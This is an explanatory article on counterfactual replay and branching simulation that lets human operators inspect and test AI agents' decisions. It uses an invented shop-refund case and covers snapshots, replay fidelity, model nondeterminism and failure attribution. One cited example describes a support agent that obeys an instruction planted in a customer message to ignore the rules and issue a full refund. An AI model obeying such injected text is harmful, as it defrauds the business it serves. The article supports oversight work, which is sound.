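# Counterfactual replay and branching simulation for human oversight of automated decisions

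## What it means to replay a decision and branch from it

Counterfactual replay is a method for checking a decision that an automated system has made or is about to make. A person restores the system to its state just before the decision, substitutes a different action, lets events run from there, and compares the result with that of the original action. Branching simulation does the same for several candidate actions, each with its own possible future. Much of the recent work concerns *agents*, which are automated systems, often language models using software tools, that choose and carry out actions. An agent may look up a customer, issue a refund, send an email and close the ticket within a minute. The *operator* is the person who reviews these decisions and can stop or change them.

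Agents' mistakes tend to surface late. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a flawed early step can affect the steps after it and show only at the end, and the same task may go differently each time the agent attempts it. So an operator who doubts a decision usually can't tell what effects it had from the decision alone. Restarting the task doesn't help much either, because the same situation may never come up again.

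### A refund, step by step

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. An online shop has an agent that handles complaints. A customer writes that a €670 order arrived nine days late and asks for compensation. The agent reads the ticket, opens the order, checks the courier's delivery date and finds the shop's policy, which refunds 20% of the price when a parcel is more than a week late. It prepares to refund €134. The policy also requires the agent to deduct earlier refunds on the same order. The operator vaguely remembers the customer's name and wonders whether the shop has already refunded something.

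Real test suites contain similar traps. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online retailer, where an agent handling a late delivery has to deduct earlier refunds, pick the current policy over an outdated one and avoid mixing up two customers with the same name.

The shop's system pauses before every refund. This pause is an *approval point*, where the operator can allow, change or refuse the action the agent is about to take. The operator uses it to **inspect** the *run*, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and what it observed after each. The run has four entries so far, and the agent didn't look at the payment records in any of them. That is a clue, but it doesn't establish that there was an earlier refund, or that the agent would have deducted it if it had known.

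Next she **restores** the *state*, meaning everything that determines what can happen next. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates the state into three parts: the environment, which here is mostly the shop's databases; the running processes, including details such as open connections and the position of a random-number generator; and the *history*, which is what the agent sees, including its instructions, messages and earlier results. This distinction is central to the refund problem because the agent decides from the history, and an earlier payment can be in the database without ever having entered the history. Other parts of the state are harder to notice. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) mentions tools' internal counters and which index a search tool uses.

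A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the state at one moment. The operator loads it into a separate copy of the system, so the live ticket stays paused and no money moves.

The operator then chooses an **override**, which is an action, observation or instruction that replaces the original. She chooses "list all refunds on this order" because substituting a smaller refund would assume the answer.

Now she lets the copy **run forward**. It carries out the override, the result enters the agent's history, and the same agent resumes work until it considers the ticket finished. This possible future is a *branch*, and one run of it to the end is a *continuation*. One continuation is rarely enough, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may act differently from the same state. Shah (2026) stresses in *Causal Agent Replay* that changing a step gives a distribution of outcomes rather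 than a single path. While the branch runs, a *simulator* has to stand in for the world. Here it is a copy of the shop's software with a dummy payment service, plus some substitute for the customer if the agent writes to ask a question.

The operator starts another branch from the same snapshot, in which the agent goes ahead with the €134. This is a *placebo branch* because it repeats the original action. It shows what restarting alone changes. Without it, she might think her override caused a correction that the agent would have made on a second try anyway.

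She **compares** the two branches. Suppose she ran five continuations of each. In the placebo branch, the agent pays €134 every time. In the other branch, it finds that a colleague refunded €50 three weeks ago. It pays the remaining €84 in four continuations, but in the fifth it reads the list, overlooks the rule about deductions and pays €134. The original action would bring the customer's total to €184, although the policy allows only €134, and the lookup prevents this most of the time.

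Last, she **commits or refuses**. To *commit* is to let an action, or a branch's changes, take effect in the real system. If she commits only the lookup, the live agent then continues on its own and may repeat the mistake of the fifth continuation, so she would want another approval point before the refund. If she commits the changes from one of the good continuations, the customer gets €84 as simulated, provided nothing in the real shop has changed in the meantime.

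### Forecast, counterfactual, explanation

The phrase "what if" covers questions that need different methods, and the literature uses "counterfactual" for more than one of them.

The question "If the agent lists the refunds now, what will happen?" is a request for a forecast. The operator runs several continuations from the present state, with new chance events in each, and counts how often the outcome is good.

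"What would have happened last Tuesday if the agent had listed the refunds?" is a counterfactual question about one past case, and that day's chance events are part of the case. If the payment service timed out and the customer wrote back angrily while the agent was waiting, a faithful answer keeps the timeout and changes only the action and whatever follows from it. The angry message may or may not still occur. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes such a procedure for language-model agents in control tasks, where a user wants to know what would have happened if they had worded a request differently. The system keeps the random draws that produced the model's original output, since it generated them itself, and infers the environment's chance events from the record. It then reruns the agent and a model of the environment with the edited request and the same draws.

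If nothing in a system depended on chance, a forecast from Tuesday's restored state would match the counterfactual about Tuesday. With language models and customers involved, the two differ, and the operator has to know which one she needs. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a claim about one particular path needs the same randomness on both sides of the comparison, while a claim about what tends to happen needs repeated continuations with independent randomness. The formal theory of counterfactuals comes up again in the discussion of investigations and appeals.

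A *counterfactual explanation* answers a different question, namely what would have had to be different for the agent to refuse. It is the smallest change of input that flips the decision of a classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) or a policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions). *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that produces such explanations for agents that play Atari games. In its Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots. The method draws an almost identical screen with one enemy missing, on which the agent would move right.

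For the refund, a counterfactual explanation might be that the agent would have offered nothing if the parcel had come six days late instead of nine. This helps show when the agent offers a refund, but it shows nothing about the €50 or the effects of paying or not paying. Olson and colleagues likewise leave the long-term effects of an agent's choices to future work.

Replay answers the forecasting question and the question about the past case. It can also check a proposed counterfactual explanation, since the operator can edit the delivery date in the history and let the agent decide again. But replay doesn't find the smallest change that flips a decision, because that requires searching through possible inputs.

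### Before the action and after it

The same machinery can be used after a run or during one, and Canale and Soulis built their test around both uses. In what they call an autopsy, a diagnosing model receives the complete run, learns that the run failed, and may choose any step at which to substitute an action. In live oversight, a supervising model follows the run and sees each irreversible action (a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment, the final sign-off) before the agent carries it out. The supervisor may step in once. It never learns whether the run was heading for failure, and some runs would have succeeded without intervention, so a needless interruption counts against it.

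A human operator faces much the same split. After the refund has gone out, restoring a snapshot rewinds the copy but does not change the customer's bank account. The shop may be able to ask for the money back, but that is a new real-world action with its own consequences. The operator can still learn whether the missing lookup caused the overpayment, whether a change to the agent's instructions would prevent the next one, and whether a complaint about the decision has merit.

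Reading the run closely can't take the place of replaying it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label assigned from a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. Shah gives an example close to the shop's. A customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The support agent looks up the order, decides to refund, and issues the payment. The payment does the damage and draws the reader's attention, but it only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

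Before the refund goes out, the operator can still prevent the harm, but she has less information than an investigator would have afterwards. There is no outcome yet, so she can only get a forecast, with nothing to check it against. An investigator can check whether the placebo branch ends the way the real run did, and distrust the simulator if it doesn't. The operator also has a customer waiting, and she has to notice that this refund, out of perhaps hundreds that day, is worth simulating.

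### What an approval prompt leaves out

Approval points are already common, but mostly without any simulation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey, found that production systems mostly request approval for one command or call at a time. In the simplest interfaces it describes, the person can allow or deny the action; others let the person edit the action's details first. Some systems are more selective about which actions need approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface for supervising agents that browse the web and handle files, and includes a prompt that has a language model judge whether an action is irreversible, potentially harmful or impactful. Sending an email or making a purchase requires the person's approval, as do doubtful cases, but an ordinary search query doesn't.

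That helps with picking the moment. At that moment, the shop's operator would see an order number, the figure €134 and two buttons, and nothing on the screen would look wrong. The facts that matter are in the payment records and in what the agent will do next. Refusing also has consequences, because an agent that can't issue a refund might offer a voucher for the same amount, which may need no approval.

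*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) argues that approving actions one by one forces people to simulate the long-term effects in their heads, which is tiring and often inaccurate. In the paper's example, a travel agent proposes a cheap itinerary with a one-hour connection, which looks fine and which the user might well approve. A preview would show the risk of delay, along with a later flight for $50 more and a route into a different airport that the user hadn't thought of. He and Lim also point out that the agent may consider many paths while planning, but the user sees only one.

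Using scenarios rather than a user study, He and Lim make a good case that the bare prompt leaves out something people need. They don't show whether people decide better with previews, and they warn that simulated futures can be wrong or too optimistic and that comparing several takes effort.

### Trial plans and debuggers

Operators in some control rooms routinely try out a change before making it. Under the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, part of the US rules for air traffic controllers, a controller who has time tests a new route or altitude as a "trial plan" before granting it.

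The restoring half of the procedure comes from software engineering, where programmers have long struggled with faults that are hard to reproduce. King, Dunlap and Chen (2005), in *Debugging operating systems with time-traveling virtual machines*, ran an operating system inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. They saved periodic checkpoints and logged every input that could vary between runs, such as keystrokes, network traffic, clock readings and the exact timing of interruptions. To return to an earlier moment, their system loads the last checkpoint before it and runs forward using the logged inputs. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, brought the technique to ordinary Linux programs with rr, a debugger that doesn't require a virtual machine. When a replayed program tries to read a file, rr supplies the result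 it recorded the first time instead of reading the file again.

Shah bases agent replay on these debuggers and treats the language model's output as one more varying input to record. But the debuggers do not branch. King and colleagues deliberately made the past unchangeable to keep a single history rather than a tree of them. This restriction allows the log to supply everything the program needs, because each request has a recorded reply as long as the program does exactly what it did before.

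After an override, the log can no longer supply every reply. The original run never requested the list of refunds, so when the shop's agent requests it, the restored copy has to produce the reply. If the copy's payment records are a month out of date, the list will come back empty and the €134 will look correct.

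## Saving and restoring the state, and checking the restoration

The shop's engineers could spot month-old payment records by looking at the date. Most gaps in a snapshot are harder to find, because the restored copy starts up normally and gives plausible answers. Finding out whether the copy behaves like the original requires a separate measurement.

### What to save

The environment data are an obvious part of the state to save. In the refund case, they include the orders, payments, courier records and policy documents, along with any files the agent has written. The history is easy to save because it is mostly text that the system already logs.

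Running processes are harder to restore. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why files and memory have to be restored together in a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs its commands. A program that has read a file keeps the contents in memory. Restoring only the files leaves the program working with text that no longer exists on disk, while restoring only the memory leaves it relying on files that have since changed. SWE-agent and OpenHands, two frameworks for coding agents, reset the files with the version-control tool Git, which does not restore the running process.

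Open connections are hard to restore because the computer at the other end isn't rolled back. A duplicated process can end up with half a connection, or with locks that nothing will ever release. The DeltaBox system avoids this by keeping the connections to the language model in a separate process that it never rolls back.

The clock matters whenever a rule depends on the date. If the shop accepts complaints for 30 days after delivery, a copy that reads today's date may refuse a refund that the agent correctly offered in spring.

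A snapshot also needs to record the random-number generator's position in its sequence. Software usually produces "random" numbers by computing a fixed sequence from a starting value, the *seed*, so two programs with the same seed get the same sequence. But a program that has already used forty numbers will get the forty-first next, while a copy restored from the seed alone will get the first.

It is easy to forget to save the model and tool versions. In *Repair or Resample?*, a study of debugging in teams of agents, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) requested a hosted model as deepseek-v4-flash and report that they couldn't confirm which revision the server had used. A provider may replace the model behind a name, so an investigator who reopens the refund six months later may be examining a different agent.

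Even a complete snapshot doesn't help if the restored system doesn't use it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. The running program kept using the databases it had already loaded into memory, and no error appeared. They noticed the problem only because they compared a *hash* of the restored data, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with that of the snapshot.

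### Three ways back to the decision

The most direct way to restore the state is to load a snapshot. For oversight, saving quickly matters more than loading quickly. The operator can wait a second for a copy to start, but the system has to save its state before every action that might need review, because nobody knows beforehand which one she will question.

Dong and colleagues measured two existing sandbox systems on coding tasks. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore it, and CubeSandbox took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. Only about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data changed from one step to the next. DeltaBox saves only these changes, which takes 11 milliseconds and happens while the agent waits for the model's reply. It restores a state in about 2 milliseconds from a frozen duplicate of the process, or in 9 milliseconds if it must rebuild the process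 from a saved image.

Without a snapshot, engineers can start a fresh environment and **re-execute** the recorded actions up to the decision, with no model involved. This needs only a clean starting point and a log, but it is slow. In the same comparison, a method that copied the files and re-executed earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore, nearly all of it spent restarting the agent and repeating its actions.

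Re-executing recorded actions can restore a state accurately. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) studied what happens when a different model takes over a coding task partway through, and re-executed 11,702 recorded actions to set up 708 branches. The commands' return codes, which show whether a command succeeded, matched the originals in 99.99% of cases, and 707 branches had no mismatches. Matching return codes are weaker evidence of an accurate restoration than matching files, and coding tasks in isolated containers are a favourable case. If a shop re-executed a refund through its real payment service, it would pay the customer twice.

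Luan and colleagues don't repeat the tools' actions at all. Their *selective replay* runs the agent software again, but feeds it the recorded replies up to the point of the override. The program they built for this, SymTrace, works as follows:

1. During the original run, SymTrace records every request to a model or tool and the reply, in order, along with the task, the starting state and the configuration.
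2. For a replay, it restarts the agent software from that task, state and configuration.
3. Whenever the software sends a request to a model or tool, SymTrace intercepts it and checks its content and position against the next entry in the record.
4. If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded reply and the software continues to its next request. If they don't, the replay stops and reports the first difference. It never skips ahead to an entry that fits.
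5. At the chosen step, SymTrace adds the override to the request and sends it to the live model. From then on all replies are new.

This works if the code and configuration are unchanged and the software always reacts the same way to the same replies. The record must also contain everything from outside that affects the software, including the order in which parallel agents took their turns.

Luan and colleagues tried the method on 536 failed runs. Without any override, selective replay reproduced the same failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when they restarted the task. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check suggested that it was wrong in a few percent of cases. The advantage of selective replay grew with the number of recorded steps it reused. It was 9.8 percentage points in the 71% of cases where the failure came so early that the replay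 reused only two or three steps, and 25.7 points where it reused nine or more. After the switch to live replies, outside changes can still affect the result. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

Recorded replies restore the history but not the environment. Suppose the shop's agent had created a voucher before it reached the refund. The replay returns the old message that the voucher exists, but the copy's database doesn't contain it, so the live part of the run won't find it. Luan and colleagues therefore limit the method to cases where nothing after the branching point depends on such a write, or where someone can safely repeat the write or restore the service from its own snapshot. For the refund, it makes sense to combine a database snapshot with recorded replies.

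### Branching without copying everything

The operator wants at least two branches from the same snapshot, but full copies of a large system take time and space. *Copy-on-write* avoids most of the copying. All branches share the original data, and a branch copies an item only when it changes that item.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) applies this to files with BranchFS, a Linux file system. While branches exist, the state they came from, which the paper calls the *frozen origin*, is read-only. The first time a file is changed in a branch, BranchFS copies it into that branch's own layer and makes the change there. To read a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's own layer, then in those of any parent branches, and finally in the origin. When a file is deleted, BranchFS leaves a marker so that the old version doesn't reappear. Changes made in one branch are not visible in another.

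A commit is *atomic*, meaning that either all of the branch's changes take effect or none do. BranchFS then invalidates the sibling branches, because they started from a state that is no longer current. After an operator commits the branch with the lookup, she therefore can't accidentally commit the €134 branch as well. But Wang and Zheng designed the system for agents that try several solutions in parallel, where the first successful branch commits automatically. In oversight, only the operator should be able to commit.

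BranchFS created a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the origin held 100 files or 10,000. A commit took 0.3 milliseconds for a kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for a megabyte. The frozen origin is a bigger obstacle than speed. A shop can't stop taking orders while the operator thinks, so her branches have to start from a copy, which can be out of date by the time she decides. BranchFS also covers only files. Wang and Zheng propose a new operating-system function that would branch running processes as well, but they haven't built it.

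Most of the shop's state is in databases, which have their own branching tools. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems and methods on five kinds of agent workload, with a limit of two hours each. None could complete all five. The two most capable, Neon and Dolt, have opposite weaknesses. Neon starts a separate computing instance for every branch. This keeps reads fast, but creating a branch takes 25 times as long as in Dolt, and switching to one takes 1,500 times as long. Neon's cloud service also allowed only 20 live branches at once. In Dolt, a new branch is little more than a pointer to existing data. But as branches and changes accumulate, each read passes through more of the storage structure, and reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower.

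Those figures come from heavy use, including a simulation with 1,000 branches. The workload closest to an investigation was much lighter. It searches for the transaction that caused an error by returning to a known good state, replaying part of the log and halving the range each time. Five of the six systems finished it. The sixth, Xata, did not, because the company had disabled the researchers' access. An operator who compares a handful of branches can probably manage with existing databases. But PostgreSQL's built-in cloning requires all connections to the source database to be closed during copying, so a busy shop would have to clone a standby copy instead.

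### What stays changed

A restoration leaves other things unchanged besides money already paid out. If the agent emailed the customer in its second step, the email is still in the customer's inbox. The courier's website shows today's status. A colleague who read the agent's note on Tuesday may have phoned the warehouse because of it.

*ACRFence* (2026), a paper on the security of restored agents, links this to the classic *output commit problem*: a system can return to an earlier state, but it can't take back output it has already sent. Some services ignore duplicate requests, which works as long as a restored program repeats itself exactly. Language models make the problem worse because they may not do so. In the *ACRFence* experiments, restored agents made different calls from before, and these got past the duplicate detection. If the shop restored its live system after a payment, the agent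 might request the refund again under a new reference number, and the customer could get €134 twice.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring even a perfect snapshot can create a situation that never existed, in which the system's internal state comes from one moment and its outside effects from another.

There are partial remedies. Dong and colleagues distinguish requests that a system can safely repeat, such as downloading a software package, from remote changes such as database writes. For remote changes, the outside service has to cooperate, or the system has to delay its output or compensate afterwards, for instance by reversing a payment. Wang and Zheng suggest holding back all external actions until the commit. That protects the customer but changes what can happen in the branch, since an unsent email, for example, gets no reply.

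### Exact replay, and replay that matches on average

*Replay fidelity* is how closely a restored system behaves like the original when nothing has changed. An exact replay repeats the original run step for step. A less strict standard is a replay that matches in distribution, where individual runs may differ but each outcome occurs as often as it would have from the original state. For example, if the live agent would pay €134 in nine cases out of ten, the restored agent should too. Matching in distribution is enough for a forecast, but not for a counterfactual about one past run.

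Exact replay usually isn't possible with a hosted language model. A model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the software picks among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but often it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which an open model was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

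The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the tiny differences pass from one layer of the model to the next and eventually affect the output. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can reverse their ranking, and the model then picks a different token and continues from it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same prompt may give one text when the server processes it alone and another when it is part of a batch.

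According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same batch always gives the same result when a typical model generates text. The lab says that parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, a common explanation for differing answers, play no role. Software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size made all 1,000 answers identical, but it runs more slowly. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a version built into SGLang, a program for running language models.

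Above temperature 0, the software also needs a fixed seed for its random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that random choices and inconsistent rounding are separate problems that each need their own fix.

Both remedies are mainly for organisations that run their own model. Shah notes that some leading hosted models don't accept a temperature setting, whereas a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model at temperature 1, and none of four calls gave the same answer again. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls did. Four calls is a very small sample. The provider may also have ignored the seed, but an operator who uses a hosted model can't rule that out either.

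Small differences add up over a whole agent run. Gonuguntla restarted the same model from the same rebuilt state at temperature 0 and compared its actions with the original ones. About half of one model's branches never departed from the original run, while over 90% departed for a smaller model compressed in a different way. None of the 359 unchanged branches altered whether the task succeeded, but this isn't very reassuring, because the models solved at most 3% of the tasks.

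Investigators should be careful about joining the end of a replay to the start of the original run, because the two may not match. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a connection error cut off one of 192 simulated episodes. The researchers replayed it with the same seeds, but the replay differed from the part of the original that had already finished. They kept the whole new episode rather than attaching its ending to the old one.

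Inexact replay can still be useful for estimating averages. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains coding agents by comparing what they did with replayed alternatives. When the researchers deliberately replaced the output of 5% or 10% of the replayed steps with output from another rerun, the share of tasks that the trained agent solved fell from 36.2% to 35.6% and 34.8%, respectively. Averaging over two alternatives instead of one recovered about half a percentage point. Each figure comes from a single training run. The errors were designed to be roughly balanced, so they mostly cancelled out. Averaging over more continuations won't correct the error from a snapshot that always leaves out the same thing.

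### Identical copies that were all wrong

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether snapshots that pass the usual check also replay correctly. They used AgentCE-Bench, an environment for testing how agents use tools, and replaced the language model with a script that always follows the known solution, so the tools were the only source of randomness. In the main experiment, each tool call had a 5% or 20% chance of failing, and the script retried failed calls up to ten times.

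With the random failures switched off, the researchers restored five copies of each of 108 states, and the hashes always matched. When they deliberately altered a single field, the hash comparison detected the change in all 45 tests.

They then switched the failures on and took 24 states from six subject areas, some a third and some two thirds of the way through a task. In each state they compared the continuation with the live run, call by call. These are the numbers of states, out of 24, in which the two differed:

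| Starting point of the continuation | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded steps re-executed with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshot, a different seed for each state | 9 | 20 |
| Snapshot, one fixed seed for all states | 18 | 24 |
| Snapshot, no seed (separate experiment) | 14 | 21 |
| Snapshot plus the saved position in the random sequence | 0 | 0 |

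With a seed for each state, the five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states (38%) in one comparison and 20 (83%) in the other. Runs with unrelated random draws would have differed in about 45% and 84% of the states, so the restored copies matched the live run hardly better than chance.

The snapshot did not include the position in the random sequence. By the time it was taken, the live run had already used some of its random numbers. Each restored copy started the sequence again from the same place, so all five had the same tool failures at the same calls, and these differed from the live run's failures. The hashes couldn't reveal this because a hash covers only what is in the snapshot. Re-executing the recorded steps worked because it used up the same numbers along the way. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position with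 the snapshot and restored it before each continuation, every difference disappeared.

Comparing the copies with each other only tests whether the restoration is consistent. Here all five copies agreed because they had the same gap. When the researchers restored copies without a seed, the copies disagreed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states. An engineer who added a fixed seed to make the test tidier would have removed this disagreement, which was the only visible warning.

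Comparing final outcomes would have missed the fault for another reason. The script kept trying until the tool worked, so the final grade was the same in every condition. A real agent might give up after two failures or tell the customer that the payment system is down, which could change the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure this because they used a script rather than a model. They also caution that the repair doesn't prove the snapshot is now complete.

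Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, followed this up by re-executing the recorded code from 71 failed runs of a language-model agent in AppWorld. They counted a replay as successful if the printed output, the database changes and the test verdict all matched. When they set the seed once at the start, 42 runs replayed successfully, and when they reset the random generator before every step, 68 did.

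Much of that gap depends on what is compared. In 25 of the runs that failed the stricter test, the first difference was the expiry time of a login token. Liu and Lu let these runs continue, and 24 ended with the right database changes and verdict, while one remained unresolved. The totals are 66 and 70 if only the database changes and verdict count, and both are 70 if only the verdict counts. In four runs the output and verdict matched although the database contained different rows, partly because of different password-reset codes. The difference in token text may still matter, because a live agent reads that text and might react to it.

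Liu and Lu also found a pair of restored states that matched on everything they had checked but later behaved differently. The same password reset request returned the same response in both but stored different data. Setting the random generators to the same position removed the difference. A second test with this pair showed that, as a side effect, the reset before every step made repeated logins produce the same token. When a test program logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first, the app rejected the first token. In the other copy, where the tokens were different, the first one still worked and the program added a playlist. The original output shows only one token, so it can't be used to determine which copy was right.

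### Measuring fidelity before trusting a branch

Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed several methods that replay agents from an intermediate point, and none reported a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. The measurement isn't complicated, and the shop's engineers could do most of it on past tickets before the operator ever sees a branch:

1. **Set the standard first.** Decide whether the question needs exact replay or a match in distribution, and fix the acceptable rate or margin before seeing any results.
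2. **Choose difficult states as well as easy ones.** In Liu and Lu's test, with the seed set once, all 41 runs with at most one login replayed successfully, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins did. A test on short, simple tickets could have looked perfect. Count restorations that crash or time out, too.
3. **Check that the data came back.** Restore several copies and compare their hashes with the snapshot. Then change one field on purpose to make sure that the comparison notices.
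4. **Compare a copy with something other than a copy.** Continue the restored system with its history unchanged, and compare it with the original live run or with a state rebuilt by re-executing the recorded steps. Use recorded or scripted actions at first, so that any difference comes from the environment and not from the model. Compare every tool reply and the stored data as well as the final result.
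5. **Then add the model.** If the shop runs its own model with deterministic software, the copy should repeat the original exactly. With a hosted model, run many continuations from both the restored state and the reference, and compare how often a chosen outcome occurs, such as a payment of €134.
6. **Trace every mismatch to its source,** fix it and measure again. Repeat the test whenever the model, a tool or the snapshot software changes.

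At an approval point, the copy has to be checked against the state rebuilt in step 4. If it fails this check, the operator should go back to reading the records herself until the engineers find out why.

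## Finding the decisive step and choosing the override

Once the copy passes its checks, the operator still has to decide which step to branch at and what to change there. Suppose the €134 has already gone out. The agent decided the amount one step before the payment, when it calculated 20% of €670, even though the payment is the obvious step to question. Listing the earlier refunds would have saved the money, but the agent never took that step in this run.

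Researchers define the decisive step in several ways, which can pick out different steps of the same run. In Who&When, a widely used collection of 184 failed runs from 2025, it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. In the shop's case that is the calculation. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions can no longer produce the correct result. By that definition the decisive step is the payment, because until then the agent could still have found the €50. Only 66 (11%) of the 596 customer-service agent failures they searched had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer over while the goal could still be achieved. These failures have no harmful step to replace, so the operator has to add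 a missing one.

### Reading the transcript

The easiest way to look for the decisive step is to read the run or have a language model read it. In 2025 the best models found the labelled step in about 14% of the Who&When runs, according to Shah. Newer models do little better if they simply read the whole transcript. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three, which scored 15–18% this way and 49–53% with the DeFA method. That method maps how each step uses information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps to their sources and effects. Plain reading still came within three steps of the labelled one in 61–73% of runs.

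Scores are higher on *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failures made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. On 300 of its text runs, Deng and colleagues measured 68–72% for plain reading and 76–80% for DeFA. But injected errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that processes each step in isolation, so it can't check a claim against earlier steps. It found the injected step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of the runs of another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56–59% on the first system. Models fine-tuned on the labels scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning text after the error, where the injection had left none.

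The decisive step is much harder to find in long runs with natural failures. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 such runs, which average 156 steps and have a median of 48 steps after the original error. In one, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly prices as the totals for two nights. A later check corrected a different part of the budget but left this mistake in place. When all six methods used the same small model, the best found the exact step in 24% of runs, and the others found it in 3–13%.

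The labels themselves are doubtful. When two people independently annotated the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in only 40% of the pairs, and in 38% they were more than 20 steps apart. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, rechecked 29 Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. GPT-5 matched 53% of the clear labels and 7% of the uncertain ones. Annotators sometimes agree much more. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), their Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning full agreement) was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. But they all read the same transcripts, and none of them replaced the step to see whether the run would have succeeded. A step they agree on is a good candidate for replay, but it still has to be tested that way.

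### Five interventions

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, a tool published in June 2026, changes one thing at a chosen step and lets the agent continue. It divides each step into the history, the action the agent draws from those it might take, and the result it observes. There are five possible interventions:

| Intervention | In the refund case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The agent decides again from the same history | How much depended on chance in this decision? |
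| Force an action | The operator inserts "list all refunds on this order" | Would this action have led to a better outcome? |
| Replace an observation | The order page now mentions the €50 refund | Would the agent have acted correctly with this information? |
| Edit the history | The rule about deductions moves to the top of the instructions | Did the agent act as it did because of what it had in front of it? |
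| Swap the model | Another model takes over from this step | Would a different agent have done better from here? |

Unlike a placebo branch, a redraw lets the agent reconsider whether to pay the €134. This is useful if the agent wavers between a good and a bad action. If it makes the same mistake every time, redrawing has no effect at any step, even though the mistake is real. Such persistent mistakes seem to be common. Canale and Soulis note that simple reruns repaired only 6.9% of the failures collected by Luan and colleagues. For a persistent mistake, the operator has to force a different action or change what the agent sees.

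*Bridge Evidence* (2026) gives an example of replacing an observation. Its method deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, replays the run from there, and repeats this for every document and every search. The paper attributes any change in what the agent does next to the missing document. This inference is valid only if the agent would have repeated the original run exactly with the document still there, and hosted models often don't repeat runs exactly.

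Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four ways of editing the history: correcting an error, attributing the same text to a different source, replacing text with neutral text of the same length, and inserting an error. Changing the source can have a large effect. In an experiment they cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it no longer appeared as their own thought. Using neutral text of the same length helps separate the effect of the content from the effect of a shorter history.

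Some questions can be answered without running the branch to its end. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits what the model sees at one decision and compares samples of that decision with and without the edit, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. The shop could use this method to test, with little compute, whether a more prominent rule makes the agent look up earlier refunds, but it wouldn't learn how much the customer ends up with.

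### The point of commitment

When the agent redraws one step, it also makes every later decision afresh. This can make a harmless early step look guilty. In Shah's example of the planted instruction, the agent looks up the order, decides to refund, and then pays. Suppose that it falls for the instruction in 60% of draws, and that it always pays once it has decided to. (The percentages are invented.)

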